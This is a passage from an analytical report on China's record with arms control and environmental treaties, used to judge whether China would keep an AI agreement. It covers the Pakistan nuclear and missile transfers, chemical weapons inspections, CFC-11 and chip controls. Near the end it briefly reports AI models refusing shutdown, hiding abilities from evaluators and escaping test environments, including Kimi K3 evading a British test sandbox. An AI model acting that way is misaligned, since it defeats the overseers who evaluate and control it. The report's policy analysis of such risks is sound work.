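On 5 February 1996 the Washington Times revealed intelligence reports that the China National Nuclear Corporation had sold 5,000 ring magnets to Khan's laboratory at Kahuta. Analysts believed the magnets were for the top bearings of centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. China reportedly delivered them in three shipments between December 1994 and mid-1995, for about $70,000. Vice Foreign Minister Li Zhaoxing did not deny the sale but called it "peaceful nuclear cooperation". That was hard to believe because the magnets went to an enrichment plant that Pakistan kept closed to IAEA inspectors.

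The Congressional Research Service judged the sale an apparent violation of the NPT. The main uncertainty was who had approved it. CIA director John Deutch thought Chinese officials at some level probably had, and the seller answered directly to China's cabinet. Officials from the Commerce and Treasury departments objected that there was no solid proof. Because the price was small, it is plausible that the top leaders did not know about the sale, even though a state company made it.

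Secretary of State Warren Christopher suspended US government financing for exports to China for about a month. Boeing and Westinghouse warned that wider sanctions would cost them business, and Christopher also wanted Chinese support for peace talks on Korea. The administration decided against sanctions, and on 11 May China publicly promised not to assist nuclear facilities without safeguards. Evan Medeiros, a historian of China's non-proliferation policy, described the bargain at the time in *China Offers U.S. New Pledge On Nuclear Exports, Avoids Sanctions*.

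Intercepts published by the journalist Bill Gertz suggest that a Chinese state company was still negotiating nuclear deals with Pakistan months later, though it is unclear whether it completed them. The CIA director's report to Congress for the second half of 1996 called China the "principal supplier" of Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. But in 1997 the Clinton administration told Congress that it had no direct evidence of transfers to unsafeguarded facilities since the pledge. The administration had a commercial reason to reach this conclusion, because its certification allowed American companies to sell reactors to China. China's conduct also improved somewhat. In early 1998, it reportedly stopped planned sales to Iran and Pakistan after American officials passed on intelligence about them.

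### The Chashma reactors

China has also built nuclear power reactors at Chashma in Pakistan, openly and under IAEA safeguards. The sales are disputed under the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports. Members agree to sell reactors only to countries that accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, and Pakistan does not.

China signed the contract for the first reactor on 31 December 1991, ten weeks before it joined the NPT. When American diplomats objected, Wu Chengjiang of the foreign ministry replied, correctly, that the NPT did not require safeguards on all of Pakistan's facilities. China signed the contract for the second reactor on 5 May 2004, just before it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose rules exempted existing contracts.

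China's later reactor exports are harder to defend than the first two. In September 2010, its foreign ministry claimed that the third and fourth reactors were "based on" a 2003 agreement with Pakistan. The United States rejects this and regards only the first two as consistent with China's commitments. American officials told Beijing that it needed an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and they planned to vote against one. But the United States did not impose sanctions over the reactors, and its position was awkward because the group had exempted India in 2008. China has kept building at Chashma, where the Congressional Research Service now counts five Chinese reactors.

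### From state transfers to company sales

In November 2000 China pledged not to help any country develop ballistic missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and promised to publish export controls on missile technology. In return, the United States agreed to waive sanctions and consider new satellite exports (Congressional Research Service, 2002). In early 2001 a Chinese company reportedly sent 12 shipments of components to Pakistan's missile programmes, and the United States imposed sanctions on the company that September. China published the promised controls in August 2002, two months before a summit between the Chinese and US presidents.

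Since then the Chinese government appears to have stopped transferring complete missile systems and ended its direct involvement in nuclear proliferation, according to the Congressional Research Service, which relies on official American sources. Chinese companies and individuals still supply parts and materials. In 2023 and 2024 the United States sanctioned several of them for supplying Pakistan's missile programme, including one that had helped the programme obtain equipment for testing large rocket motors. In March 2025 the United States restricted exports to another for contributing to Pakistan's unsafeguarded nuclear work.

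Beijing may tolerate the cheating. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, argued in 2017 that China had not put enough effort into stopping such sales and that after 20 years this "becomes a choice". The State Department found that China had failed to keep its November 2000 pledge (Hernández and Quinn, 2022, *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*). In 2022 American officials asked Beijing to investigate missile-related cases, most of which remained unresolved.

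The other reading is that the Chinese government has limited its own exports but enforces its rules badly. American intelligence described the suppliers of missile items to Pakistan in 2011 as "primarily private", and the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency testified in 2004 that Beijing did not know about some cases. Many of the goods also have civilian uses. Lyle Goldstein, a China specialist at Brown University, thinks Beijing is nervous about the trade. In Defense Priorities' *China's missile, nuclear secrets still spreading despite promises of non-proliferation, report says* (2026), he suggests that the sales may be illicit or lack the government's approval.

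Weak enforcement probably explains many individual sales, but not China's failure to act on cases that American officials have raised with Beijing. China promised in 2000 to control these exports, so it is responsible for seriously trying to do so. Its leaders probably directed the nuclear help of the 1980s, but the evidence does not show that they direct the sales.

### Broken treaties, broken promises and lawful sales

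Only the sale of ring magnets appears to have broken a binding treaty, although American officials suspected China of giving Pakistan other nuclear help after 1992. Most of the other disputes were about political promises.

| Chinese conduct | Commitment at the time | What it broke |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb design and uranium, about 1982 | Private denials, but no treaty | No treaty, but it contradicted the denials |
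| M-11 sale, before November 1991 | None on missiles | Nothing |
| M-11 shipments, late 1992 | Promise to follow the missile guidelines | A political promise, which China disputes |
| Ring magnets, 1994–95 | NPT | Apparently a binding treaty |
| First two Chashma reactors | Safeguards on the reactors themselves | Nothing |
| Missile components, 2001 | Pledge of November 2000 | A political promise |
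| Later Chashma reactors | Rules of the suppliers' group | A political promise, which China disputes |

Pressure helped produce the promises. China agreed to the missile guidelines to end the 1991 sanctions, tightened its wording to end those of 1993, and gave the pledges of May 1996 and November 2000 while sanctions were under discussion. Medeiros's *Reluctant Restraint* (2007) credits American diplomacy with a large part in changing China's policy. But new allegations followed each promise within about a year, so the promises alone were poor evidence that China's conduct had changed.

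Specific wording seems to have helped where it applied. The 1994 statement covered complete missiles, and the crated M-11s in Pakistan had probably arrived before it. But the statement did not mention components, and by 1996 US intelligence believed China was helping Pakistan build a missile factory. Beijing called that report "entirely groundless". The exemption for earlier contracts also lacked detail, and an agreed list of exempt reactors could have prevented the dispute over Chashma.

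Other changes may explain some of the improvement. China wanted American reactors and satellite business, and as it grew richer, it needed the money from arms exports less. Pakistan also learned to make its own missiles and needed parts and know-how more than finished weapons. Falling demand may therefore have done as much as China's respect for its promises to end the transfers of complete missiles.

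## Chemical plants in China: weapons inspections and the banned gas CFC-11

The disputes over Pakistan were about goods that had left China, but China's commitments on chemicals apply to factories on its own soil, as an AI treaty would apply to data centres there. OPCW inspectors visit these factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention and have never publicly accused China of a violation. Atmospheric scientists measure the gases that drift abroad from them, and in 2019 they traced a large breach of the treaty that protects the ozone layer to eastern China.

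### How chemical weapons inspections work

Many chemicals that can go into a weapon also have peaceful uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both mustard gas and some inks. The CWC therefore sorts chemicals into three schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Each year, members declare the plants that make or use these chemicals above certain quantities. They also declare plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, because a weapons programme could convert those plants.

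Inspectors see only a small part of this industry in any year. According to the OPCW (2025), they carried out 200 industrial inspections in 2024, when 5,072 sites were open to them.

| Type of site | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: warfare agents such as sarin, and their closest ingredients | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| Schedule 2: mostly ingredients with limited commercial use | 229 | 42 | 18% |
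| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene | 374 | 10 | 3% |
| Other organic chemical plants | 4,441 | 137 | 3% |

Inspectors compare the plant and its records with the state's declaration. They took and analysed samples in only six of the 200 inspections. They recorded no uncertainties, but 11 inspections left issues that needed further attention, and after 108 inspections they recommended that the inspected state add information to its declarations.

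Exporting and importing countries both declare their trade in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals to the OPCW. For 2023, the OPCW found discrepancies in 567 of the 807 transfers above the reporting threshold. Most of these discrepancies are probably clerical errors, but a diverted shipment would not stand out among so many.

Routine visits go only to declared sites. If a member suspects a secret one, it can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, which that member has no right to refuse. The inspectors need to give only 12 hours' notice before arriving in the country. The host can then keep them out of the site for up to 108 hours, and it can shield secrets unrelated to the suspicion. The OPCW's Executive Council can block a request only by a three-quarters majority.

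By July 2025, 28 years after the treaty took effect, no member had requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). No request has become public since. In March 2026, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom took the milder step of asking Russia for clarification, and Russia replied eight days later, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

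Some of the obstacles are practical. In 2025, for example, 51 members had not yet named a point of entry for inspectors. But the main obstacle is probably political. An inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser and helps a guilty state look innocent, and the accused state can demand an inspection in return. Because members don't use their power to demand inspections, a government deciding whether to cheat would have little reason to fear it.

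The inspectorate is also short of money. A quarter of its €83 million budget for 2026 was missing in November, largely because the United States had not paid its full share, according to The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). Its director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operational activities would pause in December.

### What the inspectors have found in China

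In 1997 China declared that it had dismantled a small offensive chemical weapons programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. China is one of 14 OPCW members that declared former production facilities, 97 in all. By the end of 2023 the OPCW had certified all 97 as destroyed or converted to peaceful use.

The Arms Control Association adds that more than 500 inspections have verified the dismantling, but this exaggerates how closely inspectors examined the old programme. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023) counts 621 inspections by April 2023. Of these, 475 were of industrial facilities, and the other 146 concerned chemical weapons that the Japanese army abandoned in China in 1945.

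China has the world's largest chemical industry, and in 2023 it had 1,390 sites open to inspection, about 28% of the world total. It receives more industrial inspections than any other country, but fewer than its share of sites would suggest. From 2018 to April 2023, inspectors carried out 84 of these inspections in China and more than 800 worldwide. The pandemic explains some of the gap, since China received only 15 inspections in 2022. The treaty also limits inspections of Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants to 20 a year in any one country.

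That limit makes a visit to any particular Chinese plant unlikely. The world has only 257 inspectable sites in Schedules 1 and 2, so at least 1,100 of China's must be of the other types. Even if inspectors make all 20 visits every year and never return to the same site, each of those plants has less than a one in five chance of a visit within ten years.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says every inspection has confirmed that the country strictly fulfils its obligations. Outsiders can't check this, because the OPCW keeps its reports on individual plants confidential. The inspections are reasonable evidence that China's declared industry is not making weapons on a large scale, but they reveal little about any undeclared laboratories.

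China values the treaty partly because it can use it to press Japan to remove the abandoned weapons. Japan had destroyed 118,620 of about 153,700 by the end of 2024, and Beijing complains that it has missed four deadlines. But China has opposed giving inspectors the power to assign blame. In 2018 it voted with 23 other members against a decision that allowed the OPCW to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, and then for five years it voted against the organisation's budget because it funded this work. Under an AI treaty, China might likewise accept scheduled visits but resist investigators who can name a culprit.

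### American doubts about medical drugs

The United States alleged in 2003 that China had an advanced programme to research and develop chemical weapons. Its recent doubts are narrower and concern pharmaceutical-based agents, drugs such as fentanyl that are used to incapacitate people. A dose that knocks one person out can kill another. In 2002 Russian forces pumped such a drug into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits some toxic chemicals for law enforcement, which gave governments an excuse to develop these agents. In 2021 the convention's members decided that spraying these agents was not a legitimate form of policing.

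When the US Senate approved the CWC, it required the president to report each year which countries he could certify as complying and what problems he saw with the others (U.S. State Department, 2024). Hernández and Quinn reported that in 2022 the department could not decide whether China had fully met its obligations, because of Chinese research on pharmaceutical-based agents and toxins with possible civilian uses. Bonnie Jenkins, then under secretary of state for arms control, raised the same concern at the OPCW's annual conference in November 2024, according to The Washington Times (2025).

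The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) mentions China's "interest" in such agents and leaves the details to a separate chemical weapons report. Interest proves little, because hospitals use these drugs and armies need antidotes to them. Evidence that Chinese military scientists were designing sprays or munitions would be far more serious, but the main report contains none. The United States could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected laboratory but never has. It may expect to learn little, because a small stock of a medical drug would be consistent with innocent research.

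### Biological weapons without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections that the United States could request. Instead, members exchange annual forms about their laboratories, defensive research and past weapons programmes. According to *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China joined in November 1984 and has submitted the forms every year since 1989.

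The U.S. State Department believes China had an offensive biological weapons programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. China reportedly made weapons from ricin, botulinum toxins and the bacteria that cause anthrax, cholera, plague and tularemia. China has never mentioned such a programme in its annual forms.

If the American dates are right, China violated the treaty for several years after joining. But the only production sites the department names, in Beijing and Lingbao, were active before 1972, when China was not yet a member. (The treaty opened for signature in 1972. The report wrongly gives that as the year China signed.) The department publishes no evidence about the later years and says only that it lacks the information to determine whether China eliminated the programme, as the treaty requires.

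The department is concerned that Chinese military institutes now study marine toxins, such as the poisons found in shellfish and cone snails, and leave this research out of the annual forms. American officials first raised this concern publicly in April 2024, according to The Washington Times (2024). The treaty allows work on toxins for medical and protective purposes, and one licensed painkiller is a copy of a cone snail toxin. The omission from the forms is suspicious but breaks only a political commitment. The department therefore reports compliance "concerns" about China, while it accuses Russia and North Korea of violations.

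China says it has always supported a complete ban on biological weapons, but it has done little to dispel the suspicion. In 2020 Chinese officials did not attend a video meeting about it, citing technical problems. According to The Washington Times (2021), that was the first time in four years that Beijing had refused to discuss the matter.

American politics may also affect what the public reports contain. According to The Washington Times (2022), two former officials complained in 2021 that the Biden administration had left secret Chinese virus research out of that year's report. One of them was Thomas DiNanno, who later accused China of testing at Lop Nur. Outsiders cannot find out whether the administration wanted to protect relations with Beijing or doubted the evidence.

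China admitted to a past chemical weapons programme under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors, but has not admitted to a biological weapons programme under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has none. The prospect of inspections may have made China more honest about chemical weapons. But we would see the same difference if the American assessment were wrong and China never had biological weapons.

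### How scientists noticed the banned gas

Outsiders have much better evidence of a Chinese breach of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which countries phase out gases that damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers used one of these gases, CFC-11, to fill the bubbles in insulating foam. Developing countries, including China, had to end production by 2010. China announced that it had stopped making the gas in 2007, and the treaty's fund had paid it to close its plants. Members report their own production, and the treaty has no inspectorate like the OPCW.

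Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues discovered the problem by measuring air at remote stations around the world. Sunlight in the upper atmosphere destroys about 2% of the CFC-11 in the air each year. If scientists know how much remains, they can therefore calculate how much people are emitting:

emissions = amount destroyed + change in the amount in the air

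Suppose the air contains 5.5 million tonnes of CFC-11 and loses 2%, or 110,000 tonnes, in a year. If the total falls by only 55,000 tonnes, emissions must have replaced the other 55,000. Some emissions are normal because old foam leaks for decades, but they should gradually decline.

In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Montzka and colleagues reported that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, then fell only about half as fast. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, even though countries were reporting almost no production. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere might account for up to half of the apparent rise. But the concentration in the northern hemisphere had increased relative to the southern, which suggested a new source in the north.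 In Hawaii, CFC-11 rose together with other industrial gases in air arriving from East Asia.

Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues found much of the source a year later. They used continuous measurements from Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and from the Japanese island of Hateruma. At both stations, the CFC-11 level jumps when the wind brings polluted air. The researchers used weather data to trace that air backwards, then calculated which pattern of emissions would best reproduce the jumps.

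*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019) estimated that eastern China's annual emissions were about 7,000 tonnes higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, plus or minus 3,000 tonnes. Most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Eastern China accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. The source of the rest is uncertain because the monitoring stations do not cover western China or much of India, Africa and South America.

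### The foam makers

*Blowing It*, a July 2018 report by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group based in London, had already identified users of the gas in China's foam industry. Eighteen companies in ten provinces told the agency's investigators that they used CFC-11, which they preferred because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made better foam. New York Times reporters heard similar accounts from businesspeople in Shandong. These interviews helped explain the emissions that atmospheric measurements had detected and roughly located.

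China's environment ministry promised to punish offenders but disputed the scale of the problem. It checked more than a thousand companies in 2018, reported finding the gas at only about ten, and argued that a few small illegal producers couldn't account for the emissions scientists had measured. The ministry's position was hard to reconcile with the amounts involved. Most CFC-11 stays in the foam at first, so production must have been several times larger than the extra emissions. In 2019 a panel of technical experts under the protocol estimated that explaining the rise in emissions would take roughly 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes of new production a year.

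Despite its denials, the government tightened enforcement. It shut down illegal workshops, opened testing laboratories and sent supervisors to plants that produce carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province fined a foam company 700,000 yuan for using the gas and sentenced its head to ten months in prison.

Two papers in 2021 confirmed that emissions had fallen. Montzka and his colleagues found that global emissions dropped by 26% between 2018 and 2019, to about the level of 2008–2012. Sunyoung Park of Kyungpook National University in South Korea and her colleagues estimated from the Gosan and Hateruma measurements that eastern China emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, about 10,000 tonnes a year less than in 2014–2017 and slightly below the level before the rise.

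The publicity may not fully explain the fall in CFC-11 emissions. Park and her colleagues also tracked carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12, a related gas, both of which can escape when factories make CFC-11. Emissions of these two gases fell one to two years before those of CFC-11, so CFC-11 production probably declined during 2017 and 2018. Some of that decline may have come before Montzka's paper appeared in May 2018. China was already closing polluting factories for other reasons, and some of them may have been making CFC-11 illegally.

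### Why the breach was caught and why it ended

CFC-11 is unusually easy to monitor because it has no significant natural source, survives in the air for about 50 years and spreads around the world. Although the foam makers could hide their workshops, scientists measured the gas from outside China and so did not need China's permission. Training an AI model releases no comparable gas, so this method would not work for an AI treaty.

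Even with these advantages, the first public finding came more than five years after the rise began, and tracing the rise to eastern China took another year. Suitable stations downwind in South Korea and Japan also helped. Detection came in time to prevent serious damage to the ozone layer, but Park and her colleagues estimate that eastern China may hold up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than before 2013, mostly in foam that will leak for decades.

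Stopping the breach was easy for Beijing compared with giving up a strategic weapon. Legal substitutes existed, the offenders were mostly small companies, and the central government gained almost nothing from their savings. It had much more to lose from being seen to break one of the world's most successful environmental treaties. The incentives would be very different for a secret AI project that China's leaders considered vital to national security.

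### Who was cheating

There is no public evidence that China's central government ordered or approved the production of CFC-11. The companies were breaking Chinese law and hiding from the authorities. Local enforcement failed, and some officials may have colluded. One company told the Environmental Investigation Agency that local officers phoned to warn it before municipal inspections. Producers are unlikely to have supplied tens of thousands of tonnes a year without any local official noticing.

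China still breached the protocol, which requires each member to stop production on its territory, whoever the producer is. But this was mainly cheating by companies, made possible by weak or corrupt local enforcement. The government's response supports this reading. Embarrassment over either its own cheating or its own negligence could explain why it played down the problem, but it also acted against the offenders, and emissions fell quickly. It responded much less firmly to American complaints about missile exports to Pakistan, where the evidence was mostly secret and came from a rival government.

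Air measurements in East Asia have since raised doubts about another Chinese programme. HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas that factories create as a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. China and India, the main producers, began programmes to destroy it in 2015. Kieran Stanley and colleagues calculated in 2020 that these measures should have cut global emissions by 87% between 2014 and 2017. Instead, emissions reached a record of about 15,900 tonnes in 2018. In 2023 Park and other researchers reported that emissions from eastern Asia had nearly doubled between 2008 and 2019, to about 9,500 tonnes a year.

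Either factories were destroying less of the gas than they reported, or they were making more HCFC-22 than countries had declared. This was not a treaty violation at the time, because China's duty to destroy HFC-23 began only in September 2021, when an amendment to the Montreal Protocol took effect for China. Even now the amendment requires destruction only "to the extent practicable", so high emissions alone would not prove a breach.

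## Reasons to expect or doubt that China would keep an AI agreement

China's leaders gave up little by stopping CFC-11, but many American analysts think they value advanced AI too much to give it up. Nobody can test this directly, because China has never accepted a limit on how capable its AI may become. The closest precedent is Xi Jinping's 2015 promise that China would not steal business secrets by hacking. Chinese hacking of American companies fell for a time, but the United States says China later broke the promise.

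### The argument that China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write that China favours international AI controls "because Beijing intends to cheat". They make this claim in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, an article for the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American think tank. They think American companies would obey a treaty because the law would require it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. China also trails in AI models and chips, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it secretly sped up.

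There is little evidence about China's intent. Dodge and Hochberg cite China's avoidance of trade rules and past cheating by Germany and the Soviet Union, but no Chinese document or official. Even a trailing country that planned to comply would benefit from a treaty that slowed the leader.

Their point about the rule of law is better founded. China has no independent courts, press or campaign groups that could challenge the state over AI (Wang 2026, *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*). When Lao Dongyan, a law professor, criticised plans for a national online identity system, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. A Chinese engineer who discovered a forbidden training run would take a much greater risk by exposing it than an American engineer, who could go to a newspaper or to Congress. A secret project would therefore be less likely to leak in China.

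But the Party's power over companies also means it could enforce a treaty if it wanted to. Wang notes that it barred executives of Manus, a Chinese AI company, from leaving the country while it investigated the company's sale to Meta, and then blocked the sale. Beijing could plausibly say it had overlooked small foam makers using CFC-11, but it would be much harder to believe that it had missed a leading AI company training a forbidden model.

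The legal difference between the two countries also depends on the form of the agreement. American courts can enforce a law that puts a treaty into effect but not an understanding between two presidents, so an informal promise would bind American companies no more than Chinese ones.

"In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, told Fox News, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He was contrasting AI with the Cold War nuclear rivalry, when Ronald Reagan's motto was "trust, but verify". This argument doesn't require knowing China's intentions, because if nobody can check whether China complies, even a modest suspicion is a reason not to sign.

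The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that checking compliance might be impossible because research that complies with a treaty looks the same as research that breaks it. The naval powers of the 1920s could limit battleships by weight, but the size of an AI model is a poor guide to what it can do. The institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, therefore supports talks with China but opposes any binding limits.

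This is a good argument against a ban on certain kinds of research, but a weaker one against limits on chips, which inspectors can count. Dodge and Hochberg deny that computing power can be inspected. They say that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section that makes this claim. Yet they want the United States to control chips worldwide, including those already sold. They admit that some chips get past such controls, and mention three men whom Singapore charged with fraud in 2025 over the destination of servers containing Nvidia chips. Tracking chips should be easier at sites that China has agreed to open than it is when China is trying to get around the controls. Finding chips at hidden sites is a separate problem.

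The temptation to cheat grows with the value of winning. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire, who led AI policy towards China in Joe Biden's National Security Council, puts China about eight months behind the United States. If American developers stopped and a secret Chinese programme continued at full speed, it could catch up in about eight months. It would probably need longer, because having to hide its chips would limit how many it could use.

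A stricter treaty makes cheating more rewarding, because it holds back the cheater's rivals more. China would have more to gain from secretly breaking a ban on training advanced models than from breaking a rule that only required safety tests.

### China's secrecy

China's secrecy about military matters makes any promise harder to trust. In the late 1990s, China and eight other countries voluntarily committed to report their civil plutonium stocks to the IAEA each year. China last reported a stock of about 41 kg, as of the end of 2016. China then stopped reporting while it was building fast reactors that can produce plutonium well suited to weapons. This broke a political commitment, but not covertly, because anyone could see that the reports had stopped.

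China has reasons for secrecy other than cheating. It has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, and those weapons are harder to destroy if an enemy doesn't know where they are. Chinese officials have long argued that openness about weapons favours the stronger side. McGuire adds that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they believe Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet decline.

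China might accept scheduled visits to data centres, as it does to chemical plants, but it would probably resist monitors who work inside AI companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed such monitors for American companies, but China has not, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but that no independent evaluator has a right to stay in a laboratory while it develops a model. American law doesn't give evaluators that right either.

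Secrecy is weak evidence that China plans to cheat. But even if China is honest, its secrecy leaves other countries to rely on suspicion, as it has at Lop Nur.

### Fear of losing control

China's leaders may have their own reason to limit AI. In September 2026 the country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a new version of its guidance on AI risks, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*. It warns that AI has begun to speed up its own progress by improving itself, and that this may outrun human foresight and control. It also describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from evaluators or broke out of test environments into real computer systems. One of its principles is that AI must always stay under human control.

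Reuters' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* traces this concern to the first version of the framework in 2024, which warned that future AI might copy itself and compete with humans for control. The concern extends beyond technical experts to Xi, who told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control".

If Beijing believes this, it has a reason to comply even when nobody is checking, because a secret model that escaped control would threaten China first. A hidden stock of nuclear weapons doesn't endanger its owner in the same way. But the framework also calls the development of AI the first priority and criticises countries that use export controls to block others. Zhao points out that it is guidance, not law. It therefore shows what officials worry about rather than what they would give up.

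Some of the fear is about American AI. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could threaten China's critical infrastructure. This fear might lead China to want limits on the United States, but it is also a reason to build equally powerful models in secret. Chinese models can be dangerous too. Reuters reported that Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot AI, got around the restrictions of a British test environment in August.

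*China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) argues that Chinese policymakers worry more about politics. They fear AI will produce fake videos of leaders, give the "wrong" answers about Taiwan or help a mass movement topple the Party. These fears explain why China tests chatbots before release and censors what they say. But addressing them doesn't require limiting how capable AI becomes, since a very capable model that obeyed the Party might suit Beijing well.

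Chan also reports that Chinese companies think runaway progress, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, is still a long way off. They have less computing power than their American rivals and see slower progress. Policymakers seem to agree, so he asks why they would accept a slowdown when they see no crisis coming.

This is mainly a reason to doubt that China would sign. If it signed anyway, perhaps in return for trade concessions, the same belief would lead it to see little danger in a secret project. It might also find a high limit easy to keep at first because its companies could not yet reach it. Compliance in those years would be weak evidence of what China would do once the limit constrained them.

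### The cost of being caught

Cheating would also risk China's reputation. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan. Being caught running a secret project would damage China's claim to lead the world on AI rules.

McGuire doubts that concern for its reputation would be enough to make China keep an AI agreement. He expects China to comply only if it fears that Washington would detect a violation and retaliate, and he thinks a much larger American lead in AI would create that fear. China's exports to Pakistan support his doubts about reputation, because they continued for years after newspapers reported them.

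China's dependence on foreign chips gives other countries a stronger threat to deter cheating. McGuire estimates that China will make only about 2% as much AI computing power this year as American companies will have. Chinese developers make up part of the difference by buying American chips, renting them in foreign data centres or smuggling them. If a treaty gave China a legal supply of chips, other countries could cut off that supply after a violation.

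McGuire wants to close all these routes before any serious negotiation, which would leave much less to cut off later. A treaty that let China buy chips would preserve the threat of a cutoff, but it would also give China more chips to cheat with. The threat will weaken in any case as China learns to make its own chips. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the Western advantage in chips and the machines that make them has a half-life of five to ten years.

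### Refusing to sign

China often refuses arms control agreements instead of signing and breaking them. It declined to join American and Russian talks on nuclear weapons in 2020. It held one round of nuclear talks with the United States in November 2023, then suspended the talks in July 2024 in protest at arms sales to Taiwan. A state that saw treaties mainly as a chance to cheat would be more willing to sign them.

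Dodge and Hochberg claim that China wants AI arms control so that it can cheat. But McGuire, who is just as suspicious of Beijing, thinks China is "extremely unlikely" to accept meaningful limits. China's conduct at its 2024 dialogue with the United States on AI safety also undermines the claim. The Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls.

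Sacks says that China has "already rejected" a slowdown. Amodei called for one on 12 September 2026, and two days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. State newspapers were harsher, with China Daily calling the proposal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance.

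But China did not clearly reject all limits. Amodei's essay also called for blocking chip sales to China and preserving the American lead, and Zhao reads the ministry's reply as an objection to that framing, not as a position on any particular way of slowing down. The next day Guo called for countries to strengthen safeguards promptly so that AI doesn't get "out of control", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

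China's habit of refusing agreements limits what its compliance record can predict. Suppose other countries offer China ten agreements, of which it would keep six and break four. If it signed them all, it would keep 60%. If it refused three of the four it would break, it would sign seven and keep six, or 86%. The higher figure is a fair guide to the next agreement China signs freely, but a bad guide to one it signs only under pressure, because in this example it would break every agreement it had wanted to refuse.

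The exceptions to China's habit of refusing partly fit this pattern. The missile promises fit because China made them under the threat of sanctions. The sale of ring magnets, which apparently broke the NPT, fits less well, as would a secret test at Lop Nur. The habit is therefore a reason to give some weight to a signature China gives freely, but not a reason to skip verification.

It also creates a problem for McGuire's strategy of "maximum pressure", which might persuade China to sign an agreement it doesn't want to keep. The agreement could still work if the pressure continued afterwards and cheating brought serious penalties. But after the missile promises, Washington was usually reluctant to punish China again.

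### The 2015 promise on hacking

China made its promise on commercial hacking under similar pressure. American companies had complained for years that Chinese hackers were stealing their designs and business plans. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with such thefts. In August 2015, a month before Xi was due in Washington, newspapers reported that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions.

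Both governments agreed not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to help companies compete, according to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015). The agreement still allowed spying for military or political purposes. The two sides also promised to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, set up a hotline and hold talks between ministers twice a year, but they did not agree on any inspections or penalties. NDTV reported that Barack Obama asked on the day of the agreement whether actions would follow the words, and he kept open the threat of sanctions.

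The wording left room for dispute. A hacker who steals the design of an aircraft engine may be helping the air force, an airliner manufacturer or both. To prove a violation, the United States had to show who stole the information, that the government knowingly supported the theft and that the purpose was commercial.

In June 2016 the American security company FireEye published a study of 72 hacking groups that it believed were based in China. The study found that the groups' successful break-ins had fallen by about 90% in two years. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, so the promise cannot explain all of it.

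One rival explanation is that Xi was reorganising the armed forces. At the end of 2015 he moved much of the military's hacking into a new service, the Strategic Support Force, and his anti-corruption campaign may have stopped officers from hacking for private clients. Hacking of companies also shifted to the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence agency, and its contractors. FireEye credited a combination of these reforms, public exposure and American pressure.

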